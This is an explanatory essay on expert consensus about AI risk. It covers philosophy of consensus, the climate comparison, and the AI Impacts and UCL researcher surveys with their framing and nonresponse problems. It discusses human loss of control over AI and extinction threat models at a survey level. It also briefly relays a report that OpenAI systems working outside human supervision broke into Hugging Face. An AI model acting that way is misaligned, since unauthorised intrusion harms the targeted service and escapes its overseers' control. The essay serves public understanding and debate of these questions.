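# Expert Consensus on AI Risk and the Use of Committee Testimony as Evidence for It

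## What a scientific consensus is, and which claims about AI risk it could cover

Expert consensus on AI risk is the extent to which people with relevant knowledge agree that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous and on what the danger is. Legislators and voters can seldom check the technical arguments themselves, so they ask experts, and they get contradictory answers. The Center for AI Safety declared in its 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it describes the signatories as a "historic coalition of experts". But *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of five experts answered no, and its introduction notes that there is no consensus on whether or how AI might cause human extinction.

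Both accounts can be accurate, because people use "consensus" for several different things and pack several different claims into "AI risk".

### Agreement, averages and negotiated texts

A scientific consensus is broad, but not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim, reached through evidence and criticism. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker would say that a community of experts has no consensus if even one of them dissents. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), replies that hardly any agreement in the history of science would meet this standard. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be odd to conclude that medicine has no consensus on this. Miller also calculates that if 100 people each independently have a 0.95 probability of believing a claim, the chance that all of them believe it is about 0.6% (0.95 to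 the power of 100), while the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%.

A majority is much weaker than a consensus. If 55% of specialists accept a claim and the other 45% reject it after looking at the same evidence, the question is open.

An aggregate estimate, such as the mean or median of many opinions, need not reflect any agreement. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at zero and five put it at 20%. The mean is 10%, which none of them believes. Real estimates of AI risk show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a literature review, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, but their answers ranged from effectively zero to near certainty.

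People who disagree can sign the same text if its wording is loose. Miller's example is the document that governments agreed on at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. One study of it found that the parties had standardised their demographic data but let each side interpret terms like "family planning" and "reproductive rights" in its own way. Scientists do this too, sometimes on purpose. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

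### When agreement is evidence

Miller argues that expert agreement gives an outsider reason to believe a claim only when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Other explanations are often available. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They may have closed ranks, as the geneticists did. A shared bias, or several separate biases, may also have led them all to the same mistake.

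The medical consensus on peptic ulcers was a case of that last kind. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, but the real cause was bacteria. To show this, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. Miller finds several unrelated reasons why the error lasted so long. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. According to accepted physiology, the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. And drug companies had little to gain from a one-time cure while patients were taking patented antacids for years.

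Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out such explanations. The more fully a community meets them, the more its agreement counts.

The parties must share standards, a condition he calls social calibration. They need to mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same kinds of evidence, though they can differ on deeper interpretation. For example, physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics still use the same mathematics. Debate about AI meets this condition poorly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, and that many experts who give a probability of doom don't specify a time period.

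The agreement must also rest on several lines of evidence that appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. A hundred followers who repeat their leader's opinion add no evidence for it. Agreement is worth much more when toxicologists working with animals and epidemiologists working with patient records reach the same conclusion.

Finally, the group must be socially diverse. Miller gives the example of a hypothetical consensus that passive smoking does not raise the chance of lung cancer, supported by several types of study that were all funded by tobacco companies. The evidence is varied, but industry money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. So one would want to see the same view among publicly funded researchers, and among both smokers and non-smokers.

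People suspect that financial interests could bias claims about AI risk in either direction. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026, mentions sceptics who think that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to sell shares to the public. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* relays the reply that telling the world your product could be catastrophic is a strange way to market it. Outsiders don't need to settle this dispute if they discount agreement found only inside the frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and look for the same view among people those companies do not pay.

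Miller's later survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports an objection to the diversity condition from Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that inclusive and rigorous methods for assessing evidence are enough on their own, and that too much diversity may even weaken the discipline those methods impose. The tobacco case seems to favour Miller, at least for outsiders, because they can find out who paid for a study more easily than they can judge its methods.

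Scholars also disagree about surveys. The philosopher Steve Fuller treats a poll as the standard example of accidental agreement, because each respondent answers alone and for private reasons, may read the question differently from others, and might answer differently if the wording changed. Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon argue instead that combining independent judgements is the best way to get knowledge out of a group, because discussion tends to make groups more extreme. Both points have some force, since independence protects respondents from the guru problem but doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing by "catastrophe".

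Miller also limits his theory in a way that people on both sides of the AI debate tend to forget. A claim may be true, and individual experts may have excellent reasons for believing it, even if the consensus on it fails his conditions or no consensus exists. Outsiders just can't infer that the claim is true from the experts' agreement.

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers a simpler test. He argues that a claim is safe from future overthrow when the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He advises outsiders to assess only the community, not the underlying evidence. In his account, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. That commits him to saying that the acid theory of ulcers fell short of the standard somewhere, but someone living in 1970 would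 have had trouble finding out where. Nobody routinely measures such percentages. Vickers wants an institute that would, but his pilot survey went wrong, according to the news site Coda Story. Respondents to a question about the colour of grass debated whether colours are properties of objects, and their answers were nearly worthless as data. A survey question about "existential risk from AI" will need very careful drafting to avoid similar disagreements about what is being asked.

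### The climate benchmark

Climate science is the usual standard of comparison, since researchers there have measured agreement on one fairly definite claim, that human activity is warming the planet. (The UN climate panel's assessments rest on a different procedure, a review by appointed authors.)

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes tested whether official statements on climate change had played down dissent. She collected 928 abstracts published in refereed journals from 1993 to 2003, using the search term "global climate change". The journal *Science* first printed the term as "climate change" and corrected it a month later in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). She sorted the abstracts into six groups: explicit endorsement of the consensus, impacts, mitigation, methods, past climates, and rejection. Three quarters fell into the first three groups, and she counted all of these as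 accepting the consensus explicitly or implicitly. The other quarter dealt with methods or past climates and took no position, and none of the 928 abstracts rejected the consensus.

Cook and colleagues carried out a much larger count in 2013, using 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the search terms "global climate change" or "global warming". Two volunteers from the website Skeptical Science rated each abstract, seeing only its title and text. Their endorsement ratings differed in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after they compared their reasons. A third person resolved the remaining disagreements.

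| Position on human-caused warming | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Reject | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 66.4% | (left out) |

The 97% figure therefore describes 3,896 abstracts out of 4,014, and excludes the roughly two thirds of the whole sample that took no position. This exclusion weakens the figure less than it might seem to, because scientists do not usually restate what their field regards as settled, and an abstract is short. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own complete papers, the share with no position fell to 35.5%, while endorsement among the rest was still 97.2%. However, only 14% of those contacted replied. The volunteers who rated the abstracts also accepted the consensus, which Cook and colleagues acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

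The two studies also show that the share of endorsement depends heavily on what one counts as endorsement. For Oreskes's period and search term, Cook's team counted only 28% of abstracts as endorsements, while she counted 75%, mainly because she had assumed that papers on impacts and mitigation accept human causation. Neither study found any rejections in that set, so the absence of opposition is the more robust result. The claim being endorsed is also somewhat loose, because Cook's "endorse" group combines abstracts that attribute most of the warming to humans with others that merely imply a human contribution.

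Other researchers surveyed climate scientists or classified them by their record. Skeptical Science summarises two such studies. In one, 75 of 77 actively publishing climate scientists agreed that human activity is a significant factor in changing temperatures. The other started with 908 researchers who had at least 20 peer-reviewed climate publications and found about 97% agreement among those who publish actively. Several methods therefore produce a similar figure, which is roughly what Miller's second condition requires of evidence in general.

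None of this extended to policy. Oreskes wrote in the same essay that the question of what to do about climate change was still open.

### Five claims inside "AI risk"

"AI is dangerous" is far less definite than "humans are warming the planet". It runs together at least five claims.

1. AI already does some harm.
2. More capable AI could do harm on a large scale.
3. Humans could lose control of AI, so that they could not reliably direct, constrain or stop it.
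4. The probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, exceeds some figure.
5. A given policy, such as a slowdown in development, is needed.

The first claim is about events that have already happened, and its strongest supporters are often people who dismiss extinction scenarios. Critics quoted in the AFP report published by Prothom Alo say that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and from machines that discriminate against minorities. The same report describes how OpenAI systems operating outside human supervision broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Someone can accept that all these harms are real and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

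Claim 2 depends on what "large" means. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% unless developers introduce more safeguards. The study defined catastrophic harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a software failure that killed nobody would qualify if it caused losses that large. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of mass death or extinction, though a headline could easily present it as either.

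Claim 3 has weaker and stronger versions. Someone can believe that humans *could* lose control at some point and still expect engineers to solve the problem in time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, holds a much stronger version. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". We would learn little about support for his view from a poll that asked only about the weak version.

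Claim 4 needs a number, a period and a definition, and speakers often leave out at least one. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems conform to human values, put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Published accounts give the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's figure as 10 to 20% within three decades, as above 50% in his personal assessment, and as 10% within a decade. Differences in the period may account for part of the spread. Hinton told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentage predictions are "absolutely unscientific". If he is right, experts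 could converge on 10% and still have no scientific consensus, because no body of evidence would support the number.

The last claim involves values and trade-offs as well as facts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. These researchers agree on a direction for policy but may have quite different dangers in mind.

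Experts who agree on one of these claims may disagree on the next. Anyone who gives extinction a real probability must also accept that AI could do large-scale harm, but the reverse does not hold, and neither belief determines a person's view on policy. Abbass thinks the situation is "still controllable" and rejects the extinction percentages, but he wants governments to regulate anyway. Brookings takes nearly the opposite position in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, arguing that developers must eventually face the existential risk from highly capable systems, but that policymakers should devote most of their time and energy to more urgent problems.

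A survey can also find high agreement on a statement that is none of the five. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which 77% agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks". That statement is about professional duty, and a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand could still agree with it. The figure is also well below 95%.

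### Who counts as an expert

Climate researchers could identify experts by counting papers, because someone with twenty publications on the climate has very probably worked on something close to the question. Counting papers is less reliable for identifying experts on whether AI will escape human control, since a researcher could publish twenty papers on computer vision without studying that question. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that most AI researchers specialise in one branch of the subject, and that skill in building a system differs from knowledge of how it might fail, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

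The paper is a polemic, and it uses the point to dismiss eminent sceptics as the wrong experts. But people who choose a career in AI safety mostly do so because they already think the danger is serious, so this selection effect would largely determine the result of a poll limited to them. A poll limited to people who build AI has the reverse problem, since some of them have a lot to lose if the public becomes alarmed.

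Claim 4 is a forecast, and forecasting is another separate skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, acknowledges that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting and that specialists have often done it badly. It argues that they are still worth asking because their familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. This seems fair, as long as readers treat the result as a guess.

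The relevant experts therefore differ from claim to claim. For present harm, they include labour economists, investigators of security incidents and people who study discrimination. Specialists in disease and computer security know more than most programmers about whether an AI-assisted attack could kill a million people. On loss of control, the relevant experts are the people who build and test the systems. Whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on economics and diplomacy, and partly on how much risk the public will accept, and nobody is an expert on that last question. In practice, people tend to ignore these distinctions. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, observes that political leaders often defer to a single "AI expert community", an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. It also argues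 that the public presentation of the 2023 statement as the uniform view of experts obscured deep divisions in that community.

Experts in the same field also disagree. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, acknowledge the lack of consensus in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They take it as a sign of an immature field whose members build ever more powerful machines without understanding how they work. By contrast, they suggest, nearly all the scientists of the Manhattan Project would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe. Their explanation is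 plausible, and it weakens the case for treating the disagreement as a sign of safety. But as they concede, it doesn't directly support their own forecast. It should also lower confidence in anyone's precise account of what such machines will do.

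## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach researchers who never sign open letters or appear before committees, so they seem the most direct way to find out whether experts agree. Two large surveys dominate the argument about AI risk, and people usually cite them against each other. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, found that the median AI researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable. A team at University College London (UCL) found that about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest concern.

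### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, her team didn't try to judge who was an expert. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023 they invited these people to answer questions about "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 or an equivalent donation for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

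To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone answered two about catastrophe.

One question went to all respondents. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then had to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad outcome.

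Each person saw one of three versions of the other question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
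| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The researchers rated extinction through loss of control of advanced AI as more probable than extinction through AI in general, which is inconsistent because the first is one form of the second. The median for the loss-of-control question was twice as high. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 edition had shown the same pattern (20.5% against 15.7%). No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. Perhaps a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine than disaster in general. Some people may also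 have read the loss-of-control question as asking what would happen *if* humans lost control.

Questions about dates showed even larger effects. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and her colleagues call this surprising, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and they don't know what explains it.

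### What the median and the mean leave out

Suppose ten people gave these answers to the extinction question: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median would be 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and the mean would be 16.3%, the total of 163 divided by ten. These are almost exactly the figures for the general extinction question in the real survey.

The two highest estimates account for 120 of the 163 points. Without them the mean would be 5.4%. If the person at 70% moved to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would not change. A reporter can therefore quote the survey accurately and still make it sound more alarming by choosing the mean or less alarming by choosing the median.

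Neither figure is a consensus, since only two of the ten people believe 5% and nobody believes 16.3%. The real survey answers were about as scattered as the invented ones. On the general extinction question, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points.

One could instead count the respondents at or above a chosen threshold, which is closer to how climate researchers measured agreement, but the result depends on the threshold. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. A witness could truthfully tell a committee either that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome or that most put the chance below 10%. None of these shares is close to the 95% agreement that Vickers asks for.

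Respondents agreed more on other subjects. Among them, 86% said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. These answers bear on the first two of the five claims, that AI already does harm and that it could do harm on a large scale, and on a mild form of the fifth, about policy. But they don't make the respondents natural allies of campaigners, since more than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

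The 2023 respondents were split on the pace of development. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% said faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. In the more recent survey that Sandle describes, over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but the questions differ, and given the examples above, it would be rash to attribute the whole gap to a change in opinion.

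### The edition of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures here come from news reports rather than the researchers' paper, so they include answers only to the general version of the extinction question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the most detail. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

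The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question (1,489 answers), the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and rounds the mean to 18%.

AI researchers' median estimate of extinction risk on the general question rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and the end of 2024. Reporting this as a doubling would be defensible but quite misleading, because people tend to give round numbers. Few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the respondents answer 10% or more. The share who did so was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version of the question, and 51% across all three versions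 by the end of 2024. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but these figures don't suggest that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

According to Portfolio, the organisers also think people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. A survey that finds participants through publications will gradually miss more of the people closest to the most capable systems. The results were also about 21 months old when they appeared, which is a long time in this field.

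### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers about their worries and let them answer in their own words. They did not ask for probabilities because they thought doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

This survey drew on a wider population than the AI Impacts survey did. The team collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before formal publication, and identified 165,226 authors. These included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024, the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors, in English and without offering payment. They received 4,260 usable responses, 77% of them from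 people in universities or research organisations.

The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into draft categories. The team then revised the categories and coded every answer by hand, assigning each up to three categories. The table shows the four most common worries, followed by the categories closest to loss of control and extinction.

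| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The much-quoted 3% is the 3.4% for existential risk, or roughly 126 people. It excludes the slightly larger group whose main worry was keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, more than any single category, but that is an upper limit for these related worries because one answer could count in several rows. The ranking also depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers, since the worries about how people use AI could just as well be merged. O'Donovan's team did this and found that nearly 25%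 of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Karanam, the primary coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories" and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She also notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it is hard to tell whether they meant spam or bioweapons. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve rogue AI.

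Even with those reservations, most of these researchers were not preoccupied with extinction, and they were generally optimistic about their field. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater.

### How both results can be correct

The two teams asked different questions, so the same person can contribute to both headline findings. A researcher might put the long-run chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% and be almost sure that AI will flood the next election with fake videos. If asked for the one thing that most worries her, she may well say misinformation, because it is close, nearly certain and easy to picture. If every researcher were like her, AI Impacts would report a median extinction risk of 5% and the UCL team would report that nobody names existential risk.

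Because the question asked for only one thing, a worry that everyone ranked second would get no mentions. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 97% of researchers dismiss the risk. Nor does the 5% median show that the typical researcher worries much about it, since someone can give a probability when asked without having thought about the subject before or since.

The AI Impacts and UCL respondents also look similar when the questions are more alike. More AI Impacts respondents thought misinformation worthy of serious concern than any other scenario, and it came third in the UCL answers. The two samples may therefore hold fairly similar views, measured with different questionnaires.

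O'Donovan and colleagues complain that surveys like that of AI Impacts mask diversity and uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of how people report the median, but less fair of the data, since the answers range from zero to near certainty. Their own question covers only each respondent's greatest worry, so it misses whatever would have come second. It would be better to ask the same people both what worries them most and how likely they think extinction-level outcomes are. Until someone does that, the AI Impacts figures are more relevant to the claim that extinction-level risk exceeds some number, and the UCL figures to what researchers think deserves attention first. Karanam's title asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger claim than a question about people's single greatest worry can support.

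### Whether the questions presuppose the risk

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he explains that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He says almost any result from questions like these could support alarming conclusions.

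His point about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 50% chance that it ends terribly if they do. The researcher should answer 50%, but their own estimate of disaster by this route is 5%. Quoting the answer without the assumption overstates that estimate tenfold.

The three extinction questions don't assume that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist. They refer to "future AI advances" or future advanced systems, so a respondent who thinks it never will exist can enter zero. Their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, no lower than the median on the question that does contain the assumption, so the assumption can't be what produces the 5%.

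All four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, and that alone may lead respondents to think that a sensible answer is something other than zero. This weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey never specifies how humanity would die out. There is also some experimental evidence that the format of a question can greatly change the answers. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace's team cites even though it counts against their own survey, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI under two formats. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million.

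Grace replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her main argument on framing is that the team asked about catastrophe in four ways and the medians barely changed. She adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks like misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. On the lightning experiment, she argues that a person whose real estimate is one in a million would naturally type 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see why they would type 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or much more, and that these answers can't all be misreported tiny estimates.

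The last two arguments seem good to me where they concern large answers, but the appeal to question variants proves less than it appears to.

All four versions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show how either feature affects the answers. Finding out would require giving AI researchers the lightning format, a test the published editions don't include.

Dietterich's remaining complaint is that survey respondents aren't carrying out a risk analysis, and nobody asks them to defend their numbers. Grace largely concedes this, and lists the unreliability of expert predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. She still considers the survey useful because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and thousands of answers show otherwise. This modest defence is convincing as a claim about what researchers think, but it leaves open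 whether their opinions are well founded.

Grace also concedes that the extinction questions cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to human extinction. She thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes when they had the chance. Headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the questions were not about extinction alone.

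Critics also object that the 2023 survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias. The UCL team had leanings too. Their paper opens by criticising AI safety research for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and their results agree with that view. Both surveys' questions are public, so readers can judge the wording without knowing anyone's motives.

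### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts could reach didn't respond to its survey. If their views differ enough from those of the people who did, any of the results could be wrong.

Grace's team has several reasons to think the difference is small. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so people were not storming out when extinction came up. And respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Those people can hardly have joined in order to promote a cause. Respondents who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%. (Field's survey of 111 experts, which belongs to the next section, looks more closely at what familiarity does to such answers.)

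Dietterich is himself evidence of bias in the other direction, since he is a sceptic who declined to take part because of the questions. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. Suppose that a share *s* of everyone contacted stayed silent because they would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true share at 5% or above is then 0.578 × (1 − *s*), which falls to one half when *s* is about 0.135, or roughly one in six non-respondents. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that something like 10% of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions, and she doubts that it was so many. At 10%, the median would still be 5%. The result is therefore fairly robust, though a larger group of silent sceptics could lower it somewhat.

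The team also compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The second figure supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who had ignored her own invitation. She told Scientific American that junior researchers with emptier inboxes would be more likely to take part. Median extinction estimates were 5% in both academia and industry, so the shortage of industry researchers probably didn't change the overall median much. A higher response rate wouldn't address Mitchell's other objection, that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics.

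Some selection effects may cause surveys of AI researchers to understate concern about risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to end badly are less likely to spend a career building it.

The UCL survey is weaker on this point. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% completed it and 4.3% (4,260 people) were in the final analysis, which is why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. The comparable figures for the 2023 AI Impacts survey are 15% who entered any answer and 14% who reached the last question. O'Donovan's team acknowledges some self-selection but didn't compare respondents with non-respondents the way Grace's team did.

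### The same question put to other people

Who is surveyed can matter far more than any of these refinements. Two small surveys from early 2026 asked other groups almost the same question.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published.

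A month later, Harvard hosted a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people came and 89 completed surveys both before and after the talk. The survey used the general AI Impacts question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number.

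| People asked | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% range | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | 89 | 60–80% range | 56.9% |

The typical safety leader's estimate is five times that of the typical AI researcher. Much of the gap is a selection effect, since the poll was limited to people who work on these risks, and the organisers acknowledged this when they published the results. The leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Several distinguished extinction from disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans permanently lose power.

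The Harvard audience was more pessimistic than the professionals, even before Soares had spoken. They were mostly people from outside academia who had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. The added instruction probably also raised their estimates, because it ruled out government intervention. The answer ranges may have raised them too. The middle option was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", while the AI researchers' median of 5% would have fallen at the bottom of the scale, on the border between "very unlikely or impossible" and "unlikely". Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the changes to the question, and add that AI had advanced considerably in the two years since the researchers answered.

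Those differences in wording make it hard to isolate the effect of the audience. Another item in the same survey allows a better comparison because it repeated, word for word, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which pollsters had already put to two other groups. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in 2024, as did 70% of 1,001 American voters in 2023. Among the people who came to hear Soares, 93% agreed before he began speaking.

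## Expert panels, and why disagreement persists

Survey respondents answer once, alone, and seldom learn what the others said. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from misread questions, or from arguments that many respondents have never heard. Organisers of expert panels try to remove that kind of disagreement by keeping the same people for weeks or months, showing them each other's reasons and letting them change their answers. If the members still disagree at the end, the cause is probably deeper than a misread question or an unfamiliar argument.

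### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. In the first round, each expert answers privately and can give reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and ask the same questions again. They may repeat this once or twice more. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. Misunderstandings about definitions tend to show up in the written reasons, so people can correct them in the next round.

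One weakness of expert panels is that members' answers can converge either because they learned from one another or because the outliers got tired of disagreeing. The final numbers look the same either way.

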